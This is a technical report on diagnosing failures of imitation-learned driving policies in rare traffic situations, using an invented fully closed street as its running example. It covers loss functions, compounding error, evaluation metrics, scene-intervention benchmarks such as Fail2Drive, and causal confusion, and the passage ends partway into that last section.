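# Tracing the behaviour of learned driving policies to their training data, and repairing failures in rare traffic situations

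## How driving policies are trained, and why rare situations are hard

A driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor data, the vehicle's own motion and a route into a planned path or a control command. Engineers train most of these networks by imitation learning. They record people driving, cut the recordings into short clips, and adjust the network until its output resembles what the driver did in each clip. This works well for situations that are common in the recordings and much less well for those that rarely appear, such as a flock of birds on the road or a street closed across its full width. These rare situations are called the long tail. There are very many kinds, and although each is rare, together they are common enough to matter.

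This report uses an invented case as its running example. A car is following its route down a city street, and road workers have put a fence across the street's full width. The policy plans a path straight into the fence. Someone then has to explain why, find the training data responsible, change it, and show that the change worked. Closures like this appear in research data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset gathered over two years and lists road closures among the rare events its collectors filtered for.

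### From sensors to a planned path

The older way to build a self-driving system is to split the work into modules. Perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts how they will move, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that each module in this design has a clear objective and fails in fairly interpretable ways. In the fence case, an engineer could check whether the fence is on the list of detected objects. The problems arise where the modules connect. A detector may score well on measures that have little to do with planning, and the planner receives a summary that leaves out much of the sensor data.

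An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one learned mapping whose final objective is the driving action. Guan and colleagues stress that such a network can still have structure. Many current systems compute maps, object lists or forecasts inside the network, but training adjusts these intermediate results to improve the plan.

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact driving policy named DrivoR. A vision network compresses the image from each of four cameras into 16 vectors. A second network combines these 64 vectors with the car's pose, velocity, acceleration and driving command to produce candidate paths. Each path is a sequence of poses $(x, y, \theta)$, which give the distance forward, distance sideways and heading. A third network scores the candidates, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The whole policy has roughly 40 million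 parameters. Even in a design this simple, there are two possible reasons for the path into the fence. Either no candidate stopped short, or one did and the scoring network ranked it too low.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the driving logs of the robotaxi company Waymo, in which the route input is one of three commands: go straight, go left or go right. Xu, Lin and colleagues derived each command from where the recorded car went over the following ten seconds. So if a driver met a street closed by a fence and turned right, the clip may well carry the command "right", and a policy can reproduce the turn without using the fence. On the road, a navigation system unaware of the closure would still command "straight".

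Companies that put learned policies on public roads in 2026 mostly combine them with other software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, with detailed maps as one more input. It also rejects a pure end-to-end design. In Waymo's system, a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit that September, NVIDIA runs a learned stack beside a conventional one, and an arbitration layer chooses between their paths, while the Japanese company Turing is testing a single model that converts input from seven cameras into control commands. A PwC consultant told the summit that a hybrid of rules and end-to-end learning had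 become the mainstream approach. Anyone tracing a wrong action in a deployed car therefore first has to determine whether the path came from the policy or from a layer around it.

### The imitation loss

Training needs a single number that measures how badly the policy currently reproduces the recordings. In its simplest form that number is an average over clips:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

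Here $N$ is the number of clips, $x_i$ is the input in clip $i$ (images, the car's own motion and the route command), and $y_i$ is the path the driver then took. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the function $\ell$ measures the distance between the planned path and the driven one. Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers $L$.

For DrivoR, Kirby and colleagues define $\ell$ as the sum of absolute differences between the poses of the two paths, and they count only the candidate path closest to the human's. The other candidates can therefore differ, which keeps the set diverse. The scoring network learns from a second loss that compares its scores with those of a rule-based evaluator, so part of DrivoR's training signal does not come from imitation. Other developers refine an imitation-trained policy with reinforcement learning,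 in which the policy drives in simulation and receives a score for the result. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) treat imitation as a way to start training a policy rather than to finish it.

Three features of the formula matter for the rest of this report. First, the target $y_i$ records what the driver did but not why, so a policy can lower its loss by relying on something that accompanied the action without causing it (causal confusion). Second, every clip has the same weight, $1/N$. Third, every input $x_i$ comes from a road position that a competent driver had reached.

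### Why small errors compound

The last of those features stops holding as soon as the policy drives. A small steering error moves the car to a position that no driver in the recordings occupied, so the next input is less familiar and the next error tends to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the classic statement of the problem, points out that one mistake can lead to observations completely unlike those in the demonstrations.

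*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of how bad this can get, building on a result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a drive lasts $H$ steps, the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and it never recovers from its first error. The first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the $H-t+1$ steps from there on are lost. Summing over all $t$ gives an expected loss of at most about $\epsilon H^2$, compared with $\epsilon H$ if errors did not affect later steps. As an invented example, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over 100 steps gives an expected loss of 0.1 steps if errors do not affect later steps, and 4.9 steps if the policy never recovers. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the second figure to 18.8, almost four times as much.

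"Stays lost" is a pessimistic assumption for a car, which can usually correct a drift of a few centimetres. However, the 2020 analysis shows that no learning algorithm can avoid the $H^2$ growth without some further assumption. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in the worst case the error grows exponentially with the length of the drive. This can happen even where the physical system is stable, because the instability arises in the feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. The paper also finds that demonstrations with good coverage avoid the problem, which suggests that the content of the training set, and not only its size, helps determine how a policy behaves once it leaves the recorded path.

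### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's planned path with a recording, without letting the policy drive. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in simulation or on a road, so its actions change its later inputs. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they leave out this feedback, which makes errors compound.

Researchers long scored open-loop tests by displacement error, the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven policies' published displacement errors with their closed-loop scores and found no significant relation. They report a rank correlation of −0.36. Recomputing it from their table gives −0.14, which is no stronger evidence of a relation. Of the seven policies, UniAD had the smallest displacement error but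 the second-worst closed-loop score.

Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, report that in simulated drives by one policy, VaVAM, the plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path than the plans from completed drives, with median distances of 1.2 and 2.0 metres. When they smoothed the middle of each planned path and left its endpoint alone, the average distance to the human path changed by only about three centimetres, but the policy's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. The raw plans contained jerks and sudden turns that a car's controller cannot follow well but that barely affect the average distance to the human path.

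Newer measures therefore score the quality of the driving. The one that recurs most in later sections is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define as a product of penalties multiplied by a weighted average:

$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

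| Sub-score | What it checks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | no collision for which the car is at fault | 0, ½, 1 |
| DAC | the car stays on drivable ground | 0, 1 |
| DDC | it keeps to the legal driving direction | 0, ½, 1 |
| TLC | it obeys traffic lights | 0, 1 |
| EP | progress along the route | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | a safe time margin before any collision | 0, 1 |
| LK | lane keeping | 0, 1 |
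| HC, EC | smoothness of the motion | 0, 1 |

A path that leaves drivable ground scores zero however smooth it is. A path that breaks no rule but makes little progress, with a hypothetical EP of 0.2, still scores 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale of 100. A filter removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the same scene broke it too. For example, a path that briefly crosses into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle is not penalised if the human did the same.

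Cao and colleagues apply the score in two stages. The policy first plans four seconds from a real recorded moment, then plans again from several synthetic views, rendered in advance, of places the car might have ended up. The evaluator weights each second-stage score by how close that place is to the end of the first plan, and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. This restores some of the missing feedback without a full simulation. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, against 70% for the best single-stage version. But those planners received ground-truth object positions instead of camera images, and the comparison left out three of the nine sub-scores, so the figure may not hold for camera-based policies.

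EPDMS scores from the original evaluation code are not comparable with those computed after a correction to the human filter, and *DriveFuture* (2026) reports the two separately. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that on navhard, the difficult two-stage test set, the score varies by about one point between training runs and by up to two points between epochs (passes through the training data) of a single run. A one-point gain on navhard is therefore very weak evidence that a repair worked.

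Closed-loop studies mostly use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Wang and colleagues give the formulas for its two measures, the driving score and the success rate. The driving score multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages the results over all routes. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores $100 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 42$. The success rate is stricter because it counts only routes completed without any infraction. Scores also depend on how the protocol treats slow driving. The policy Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 when slow driving counts as an infraction and 73.86 when it is reported separately.

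Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the closed-loop driving score and PDMS, the open-loop measure that preceded EPDMS, but from only eight policies. SafeDrive had the best collision and road-keeping figures of the eight and ranked third on PDMS, but it fell to fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slowness and timeouts. A policy trained to stop for fences could drop in the closed-loop ranking for the same reason if it starts stopping for everything.

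Xu, Lin and colleagues raise a different objection, that the PDMS family of metrics is poorly suited to rare situations. These metrics need annotated positions for everything the car might hit, but a flock of birds can't be sensibly marked with a box. They also penalise leaving the road, which may be the right thing to do in an emergency. The researchers instead had experts rate alternative paths and scored policies against those ratings.

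### The arithmetic of rare situations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fully blocked road appears in 1 of every 100,000 clips, so a training set of a million clips contains about 10. Each clip has weight $1/N$, so those 10 together carry one hundred-thousandth of the loss's total weight. If the policy's average error is 20 metres on them and 0.5 metres on ordinary clips, they contribute $20 \times 0.00001 = 0.0002$ metres to $L$. Reducing the error on ordinary clips by 0.1% lowers the loss by 0.0005 metres, more than twice as much as eliminating the error on blocked-road clips.

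*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) expresses this in general form as $R(f)=\sum_z p(z)\,r_f(z)$. The average risk $R(f)$ of a model $f$ is a sum over kinds of situation $z$, with the frequency of each, $p(z)$, multiplied by the model's error on it, $r_f(z)$. If $p(z)$ is small enough, even an enormous $r_f(z)$ can have little effect on the average. Test sets can also miss these errors, since a random sample of 10,000 clips would contain no blocked road about nine times in ten.

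Real frequencies are hard to find, and the best public figure comes from Xu, Lin and colleagues. They ran an automatic search over 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the original miles. This share covers eleven categories, from construction zones to debris and cyclists, so any single kind of situation is rarer. If we treat miles and clips as interchangeable, the invented rate of 1 in 100,000 for full closures would make them one-thirtieth of Waymo's long tail, which does not seem unreasonable.

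Other recent datasets are less useful for estimating how often situations occur, because their makers selected for difficulty. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20,000 clips from logs that engineers at Motional had already filtered. A language model rated each candidate clip for difficulty, and human experts confirmed 81.72% of the clips it selected. The proportions of situations in the dataset therefore reflect this selection rather than how common they are in traffic. The dataset with the road closures counts night driving, overtaking and lane changes as long-tail because its recordings contain few of them, which is a much looser standard than Waymo's.

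In *nuReasoning*, Huang and colleagues include a clip only if the unusual element changed what the driver did, so they exclude clips in which the driver simply passed an unusual object. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but the excluded clips may be the interesting ones for someone tracing a failure. For example, a thousand recordings of drivers passing a fence that closes half the street could be what trained the policy to keep going.

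Scarcity also makes learning noisier, a problem that Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). Safety-critical events are so infrequent, and the conditions around them so varied, that most of the available data carry very little information about them. Liu and Feng argue that the rarity of these events causes the problem, whether or not the distribution of events has a long tail in the statistical sense. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from.

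Their mathematical version concerns the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. Training estimates it from a random batch of clips. Let $p$ be the probability that a clip shows the rare event, and suppose ordinary clips add only noise that averages to zero. Setting their contributions to zero would then give a filtered estimate with the same average. If the typical size of a clip's contribution does not depend on whether the clip is rare, the ordinary estimate has at least $1/p$ times the variance of the filtered one. If 1 in 100,000 clips shows a blocked road, that factor is at least 100,000. Because variance is inversely proportional to batch size, the ordinary estimate would need at least 100,000 times as many clips per step to match the filtered one.

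These assumptions are strong, because in imitation learning ordinary clips do move the parameters, at least until the policy fits them. Liu and Feng's worked example is also a different task, training a model to control hostile traffic for testing, and they say the conditions are mainly there to simplify the theory. The direction of the result is still plausible for a policy that already drives well on ordinary roads, because what it still has to learn is in the rare clips and the rest is mostly noise. Liu and Feng also note that standard methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios up to about a thousand to one, while the ratio in driving perception is often more than a million to one.

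### Two questions about cause

Asking why the policy drove at the fence can mean two things, and the methods for answering them have little in common.

The first question is which element of the scene caused this action. To answer it, an engineer keeps the policy fixed, changes one element of the scene, and runs the policy again. The engineer might remove the fence's warning lights or the van parked beside it, or close a gap between two panels. If closing the gap makes the car stop, the gap was a cause of the action in this scene.

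The other question concerns training: which content of the training set caused the policy to respond to such a scene in that way? Now the scene stays fixed and the training set changes. Let $D$ be the original set and $D'$ a changed one, with some clips removed, added or reweighted. Let $A$ be the whole training procedure, $s$ the blocked-road scene, and $b$ a measured behaviour, for instance how many metres the planned path runs beyond the fence. The causal effect of the change is

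$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[b(A(D'),s)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[b(A(D),s)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the clips. Measuring $\Delta$ means training the policy again on $D'$, which is counterfactual retraining. The averages are necessary because two runs on identical data already yield different policies, as the one-point swings in EPDMS show. The cost is plain too. Even DrivoR, small by current standards, takes ten passes over its data on four data-centre processors, and nobody will repeat that for each of a million clips. Influence scores are attempts to estimate $\Delta$ for individual clips without the retraining.

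Answering one question does not answer the other. Suppose the scene test shows that the gap between the panels triggers the path. The training cause might be the many clips in which drivers steered through gaps in half-closed streets. Removing some of these clips might fix the failure but also make the policy stop at half-closed streets, where it should drive on. The cause might instead be that too few clips show a driver meeting a closed street and turning around. The definition covers this case too, because $D'$ may contain clips that nobody has recorded yet.

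## Reproducing a failure and finding what in the scene triggers it

A log of a car driving towards a fence records the behaviour of the whole vehicle, not just the policy. An engineer has to show that the policy produced the car's path, and would produce it again, before asking what in the scene triggered it.

The easiest check is to feed the logged camera images, speed and route command back into the same version of the policy and compare the new path with the logged one. Some policies choose their plans partly at random, so the engineer either fixes the random seed or repeats the query many times. If the policy does not reproduce the logged path, the cause may be something simple, such as a dropped camera frame or a different software version.

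The engineer then rebuilds the street in a simulator and lets the policy drive, to see whether the car would have corrected the bad plan a second later. Simulated drives do not repeat exactly. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scene five times with the same traffic seed in CARLA, the standard open-source driving simulator. They got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The drives matched until a collision and then diverged. Bulat and colleagues therefore treat every drive as one sample from a distribution, so the engineer should try to reproduce a failure rate rather than a single crash.

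Other parts of the vehicle can also cause a failure. Wan, Huai and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, test for this by replacing components with idealised substitutes. They can do this in a simulator because it holds the true state of the world. In their example, two obstacles beside the road make a car stop permanently. The car still stops when they replace every component except planning, so planning is the cause.

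An end-to-end policy merges perception, prediction and planning, so here the method applies to everything around the network. The engineer supplies the true position and a correct map, moves the car exactly along the planned path to remove control errors, and switches off any hand-written rules. Such rules can change the outcome a good deal. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a layer that checks each planned path and builds a recovery manoeuvre if it rejects them all, and adding this layer raised the success rates of three policies without retraining. Remote staff can also affect the outcome, which in one incident with a school bus depended on a remote worker's answer. If the policy still drives into the fence with everything around it idealised, the failure belongs to the policy. This is true even if the route command was "straight", because the right response to that command at a closed street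 is to stop.

### From one crash to a failure class

One reproducible crash doesn't show how far the problem extends, so the engineer writes down the suspected failure class as a claim that could be proved wrong, such as "The policy drives on when a barrier spans the whole street, the barrier has visible gaps, and no vehicle stands in front of it." A colleague can use this claim to decide which recordings to look for, and the engineer can later vary its three conditions.

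Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, automates this step with an in-house tool called Meteor, described in *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). A vision-language model first indexes millions of hours of driving. For each clip, it writes a description of about 120 words, scores properties such as visibility and rarity, and assigns categories such as weather and road structure. When the current driving model fails on a training example, an AI agent proposes a cause in words, for example that the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it ranks something highly as a person. The agent then turns this hypothesis into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", re-ranks the results, and runs the model on the most informative ones. It accepts the hypothesis if the loss on those scenes is significantly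 higher than the average loss.

The aim is to separate weaknesses that recur from single odd frames, such as a mislabelled image. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express it as a game between training and search:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(c)}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $c$ is a failure class that the agent can name, and $G(c)$ supplies varied examples of it. The search looks for the class with the worst average error, and training then lowers that error. Because the error is averaged over many examples, one bad label has little effect. Unlike the ordinary imitation loss, the formula does not weight a class by its frequency, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

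Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) gives a second example, more like the fence case. The driving system missed hazards on the road, and Meteor produced the hypothesis that the system under-ranks small or low obstacles that blend into the surface. When recordings run out, a companion tool, Genario, generates synthetic ones. All of this is the company's own account, and neither text reports how many hypotheses passed the test or how much the driving improved.

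Passing the acceptance test is also fairly weak evidence of a cause. Partly hidden pedestrians are hard for any detector, so scenes that contain them will show above-average loss even if the missing legs are irrelevant and the real problem is low contrast. A stricter test would compare these pedestrians with others who are just as small and dark but have visible legs. Recordings seldom contain such matched pairs, which is the main reason for editing scenes instead.

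### Scene intervention as a controlled experiment

The effect of such an edit, or scene intervention, is a difference between two averages, with everything else held fixed:

$$\tau_e=\mathbb{E}\big[b(\pi,s_e)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[b(\pi,s)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the original scene, and $s_e$ is that scene after the change $e$. The behaviour $b$ can be an action, such as whether the car stops, or a driving score. The averages run over everything random in a drive, including traffic, simulator noise and any sampling inside the policy.

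In an invented example, the car hits the fence in 18 of 20 drives when there is a gap between two panels, and in 3 of 20 when another panel closes the gap. The estimated effect of closing the gap on the collision rate is $0.15-0.90=-0.75$, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.95 to −0.55. Three drives of each version would not be enough. For example, if the car hit the fence in all three drives with the gap and in one of three without it, Fisher's exact test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.2.

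Closing the gap also adds a panel, so even in the larger experiment the car may stop because it sees more fence. A control would put the extra panel in front of a solid part of the fence and leave the gap open. If the car still drives on, the gap is the better explanation.

Removing elements one at a time can also miss causes that duplicate each other. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left while two road users each block its way. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the car's behaviour, so the test would count both as irrelevant. The engineer can also delete them together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so in practice the engineer has to choose which ones to try.

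### Editing a scene without spoiling it

A simulator gives the most control. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) deletes each object in turn from a CARLA scene and measures that object's relevance by the resulting change in driving. Its policy, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so a deletion leaves no visual trace. Adding objects is less reliable. Bulat and colleagues considered 23 roadside objects for one experiment. Seven passed every geometric check but then tipped, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the physics engine ran. An engineer who doesn't check how added objects behave under physics may measure the policy's response to an object that has moved or fallen over.

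Another option is to reconstruct a recorded street with neural rendering and then insert or remove objects. The images look much more like real camera input than CARLA's do, but Bulat and colleagues consider the method too resource-intensive for the many repeated drives they need. They also regard certifying the geometry of such scenes as an open problem.

The third approach edits the recorded images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects mentioned in driving models' written reasoning. They located each object with a detector, tracked its outline through every frame and camera in which it appeared, and used a generative model to fill in the background. Five annotators rated three removal methods. The best averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40, probably because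 it also erases shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, such as those where a car had been removed but the red glow of its taillights remained.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how clean such edits are. They removed pedestrians from real frames, and an independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and 8.5% of the edited ones. To test whether policies react to the patch of invented background, they pasted similar patches onto empty road. The policies responded 5–17% as strongly as they did to removing a pedestrian. A large effect can therefore be trusted, but the patch could account for a good part of a small one.

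Erasing an object from the image can leave its effects elsewhere in the recording. Manalu and colleagues keep the car's recorded motion when they remove an object. If the driver was already braking for a pedestrian, the policy still receives a history of braking and may keep slowing for that reason. Other traffic may also keep reacting to the missing object. In the fence case, if the recording showed the cars ahead turning around, the scene would still be unusual without the fence, so a continued stop would be weak evidence that the fence was not the trigger.

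### Fail2Drive and the blocked road

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built the *Fail2Drive* benchmark from scene interventions. It has 100 pairs of CARLA routes, which average 219 metres. The routes in each pair share the same location, road and traffic settings, but one is a standard situation of the kind the policies trained on, and the other introduces a change from one of 17 new scenario classes. They ran seven learned policies and a rule-based expert on the benchmark, each with three seeds.

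| Policy | Success, standard routes (%) | Success, changed routes (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

The learned policies' success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15.0 percentage points. Newer policies start higher and fall by similar proportions. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *BLUE* that BridgeDrive's success rate fell from 95.0% to 75.0% and TFv6's from 93.3% to 70.7%.

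Gerstenecker and colleagues sort the classes into four categories and report scores for the four policies that handle the standard routes well, using the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. In the robustness category, where the change should not matter (for instance, a construction site in the opposite lane), scores fell by only about 4% on average. They fell by 7.2% where the car had to slow or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, and by 33.6% where it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. The largest drop, 53.6%, came in the behaviour category, which requires actions that rarely appear in the training data.

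The fully blocked road belongs to that last category. Trucks, vans or hay bales close the road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score even though it receives the true position of every object, so poor perception cannot explain its failure. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%, but in one example it detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

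In a related class, a large wall stands across the road, and in four of the five cases it carries a printed picture of a road. The scores of all four policies dropped from around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the picture and identified a car in it. The picture may make things worse, but it isn't necessary for the failure, because a harmonic mean of zero implies that the policies also failed at the fifth wall, which has a plain brick texture. TransFuser++ failed too, although it has a laser scanner (lidar), which measures distance directly.

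How precisely a pair of scenes isolates the trigger depends on the class. The cleanest pairs differ in one detail, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The sticker did not affect three policies, but SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of routes. SimLingo still recognised the sign but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises. At construction sites, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign, and PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones but left the sign.

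The blocked-road pairs are less informative because the standard route in each pair is an empty road. The drop is therefore between following a clear lane and stopping for a complete blockage. It could come from the unfamiliar object, its position across both lanes, or the policy never having learned to wait. To distinguish these causes, an engineer would need intermediate scenes, such as one where the same truck blocks only one lane.

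The expert's small drop shows that almost all the routes are solvable. It doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better, because the expert reads the simulator's internal state and the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. A route that the expert fails may also still be solvable. In Bulat and colleagues' own scenes with a vending machine at the edge of the lane, the expert hit the machine in all 36 drives although there was always room to pass.

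The simulation has other limits. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to controlled comparisons within it. The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, about six pairs each, and all come from one simulated town, so the figures for single classes are rough. Waiting 60 seconds for a blockage to vanish is also unrealistic when the blockage is a fence, since the sensible action is usually to turn around.

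### Narrowing the gap step by step

A test with two conditions can show that a blockage matters, but not where the policy's response changes. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on either side of a road and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to zero in 12 steps. They counted gaps under 2.30 metres as blocked because the car needs that much room for its body, its mirrors and a safety margin. Four of the steps had gaps below that limit, giving 12 blocked drives per policy.

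TFv6 and TransFuser++ stopped in all 12, and HiP-AD in 11. BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped, even when the parked cars met in the middle, so they had no threshold to find. TFv6 had a cautious threshold, switching from stopping to driving at a gap of about 2.82 metres. A repair for TFv6 would move this threshold, while BridgeDrive and SimLingo still have to learn to stop in this situation.

The result for TransFuser++ seems inconsistent with Fail2Drive, where it did not stop reliably for trucks, vans and hay bales. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but stopping for one kind of blockage evidently does not guarantee stopping for another. Bulat and colleagues also tested the effect of object type more directly by placing 14 different objects half a metre into the lane, with plenty of room to pass. TFv6 stopped for a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three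 drives each, and passed the other 12 objects every time. That is only four stops in 42 drives, and they say more runs are needed to confirm the result.

The same experiment shows why the choice of $b$ matters. On the blocked gaps, SimLingo averaged a driving score of 52.2 by pushing through, while the policies that always stopped scored about 40. An engineer measuring the effect of closing the fence by driving score could conclude that hitting it was an improvement. It is safer to record separately whether the car tried to pass and whether it touched anything.

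### Deleting road users who should not matter

Deleting irrelevant road users from a scene should leave the car's plan unchanged, unlike most of the edits described so far. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) turned this requirement into a benchmark using Waymo's motion dataset. Five people reviewed each scene and marked every road user who might influence the driver. The researchers kept every road user that at least one reviewer had marked, 13% on average, and deleted the rest.

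The tested models forecast the path of Waymo's car from object tracks, but do not drive it. Each model produces several candidate paths, and the error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest candidate. For the model MultiPath++, the mean error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because decreases in many scenes largely cancelled increases in others. The average size of the change per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models, the per-scene change was 25–38%. The error changed very little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as eight.

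Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned accidental associations, such as with the number of cars in a distant car park, or may use parked cars to infer where the road is. They also suggest that the edit itself may contribute, since deleting most of the traffic produces unusually empty scenes. When they deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Some of the larger change is therefore probably due to the number of road users deleted.

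Yang and colleagues apply the idea to six released driving policies and real camera images. For each frame, they compare the plan before and after deleting a pedestrian. As a control, they also compare it before and after giving the image a night-like tint, which should not alter the correct path. Deleting the pedestrian changed the plan more than the tint did in only 4–23% of scenes, depending on the policy. Several policies also changed their plans when pedestrians who required no reaction were removed. On the measure used for this test, where 1 means no change and 0.8 is the passing mark, SimLingo scored 0.44, which is what a steady shift of about 0.4 metres would give.

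They also looked at the 787 combinations of scene, policy and speed in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of that person's later position. Showing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these (1.9%). I would not read this as the rate at which these policies avoid people on the road. The recorded car was standing still in most scenes, so the researchers gave the policies a speed of 4 or 8 metres per second as input. For policies that also receive earlier frames, the images then disagree with that speed. The test is also open-loop and covers only 2.5 seconds, so it leaves out any later braking.

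Researchers can also delete a road user inside the network. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) does this in the planner SparseDrive by setting the internal features of one detected road user to zero and rerunning only the planning stage. This avoids retouching images, but it tests only what the planner does with that detection, and other features may still contain information about the same road user.

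### From test result to likely cause

Different results from these tests suggest different causes, listed below. No single result is enough to be certain of a cause, so the last column gives a check that could show it is wrong.

| Test result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The logged input does not reproduce the planned path | Logging fault, version mismatch or random sampling | Repeat with the exact software and several seeds |
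| The policy alone stops, but the vehicle drove on | Route, control, hand-written rules or remote staff | Restore these one at a time |
| The car fails in only some repeated drives | The scene lies near the policy's stopping threshold | Vary the gap width in small steps |
| The car fails here but not in similar scenes | The failure class is too broad, or the scene is a one-off | Restate the class and search again |
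| The car still fails when given true object positions | Planning, not perception | Compare familiar and unfamiliar obstacles |
| One edit changes the action and a control edit does not | The edited element triggers the action in this scene | Repeat the edit across the failure class |
| Irrelevant edits move the path just as much | General instability, or traces left by the editing | Paste patches on empty road |
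| No single deletion matters, but a joint deletion does | Several elements each suffice | Delete smaller combinations |
| Swapping an object for one of equal size changes the action | Reliance on appearance | Vary colour, texture and shape separately |
| The car drives on at every gap width, including zero | No learned stopping response to this kind of blockage | Search the training set for clips of drivers stopping at one |

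## Recognising when the data taught the policy a wrong cue

Editing a scene can only find triggers that are in the street. Suppose the car drives at the fence however the engineer changes the panels, but stops when the engineer gives the policy a lower speed reading or a different route. This is a case of causal confusion, because the trigger is an input that carries no information about the fence but was correlated with the drivers' actions in the recordings.

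### Why the loss favours the wrong cue

The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), compares two hypothetical networks of the same design. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

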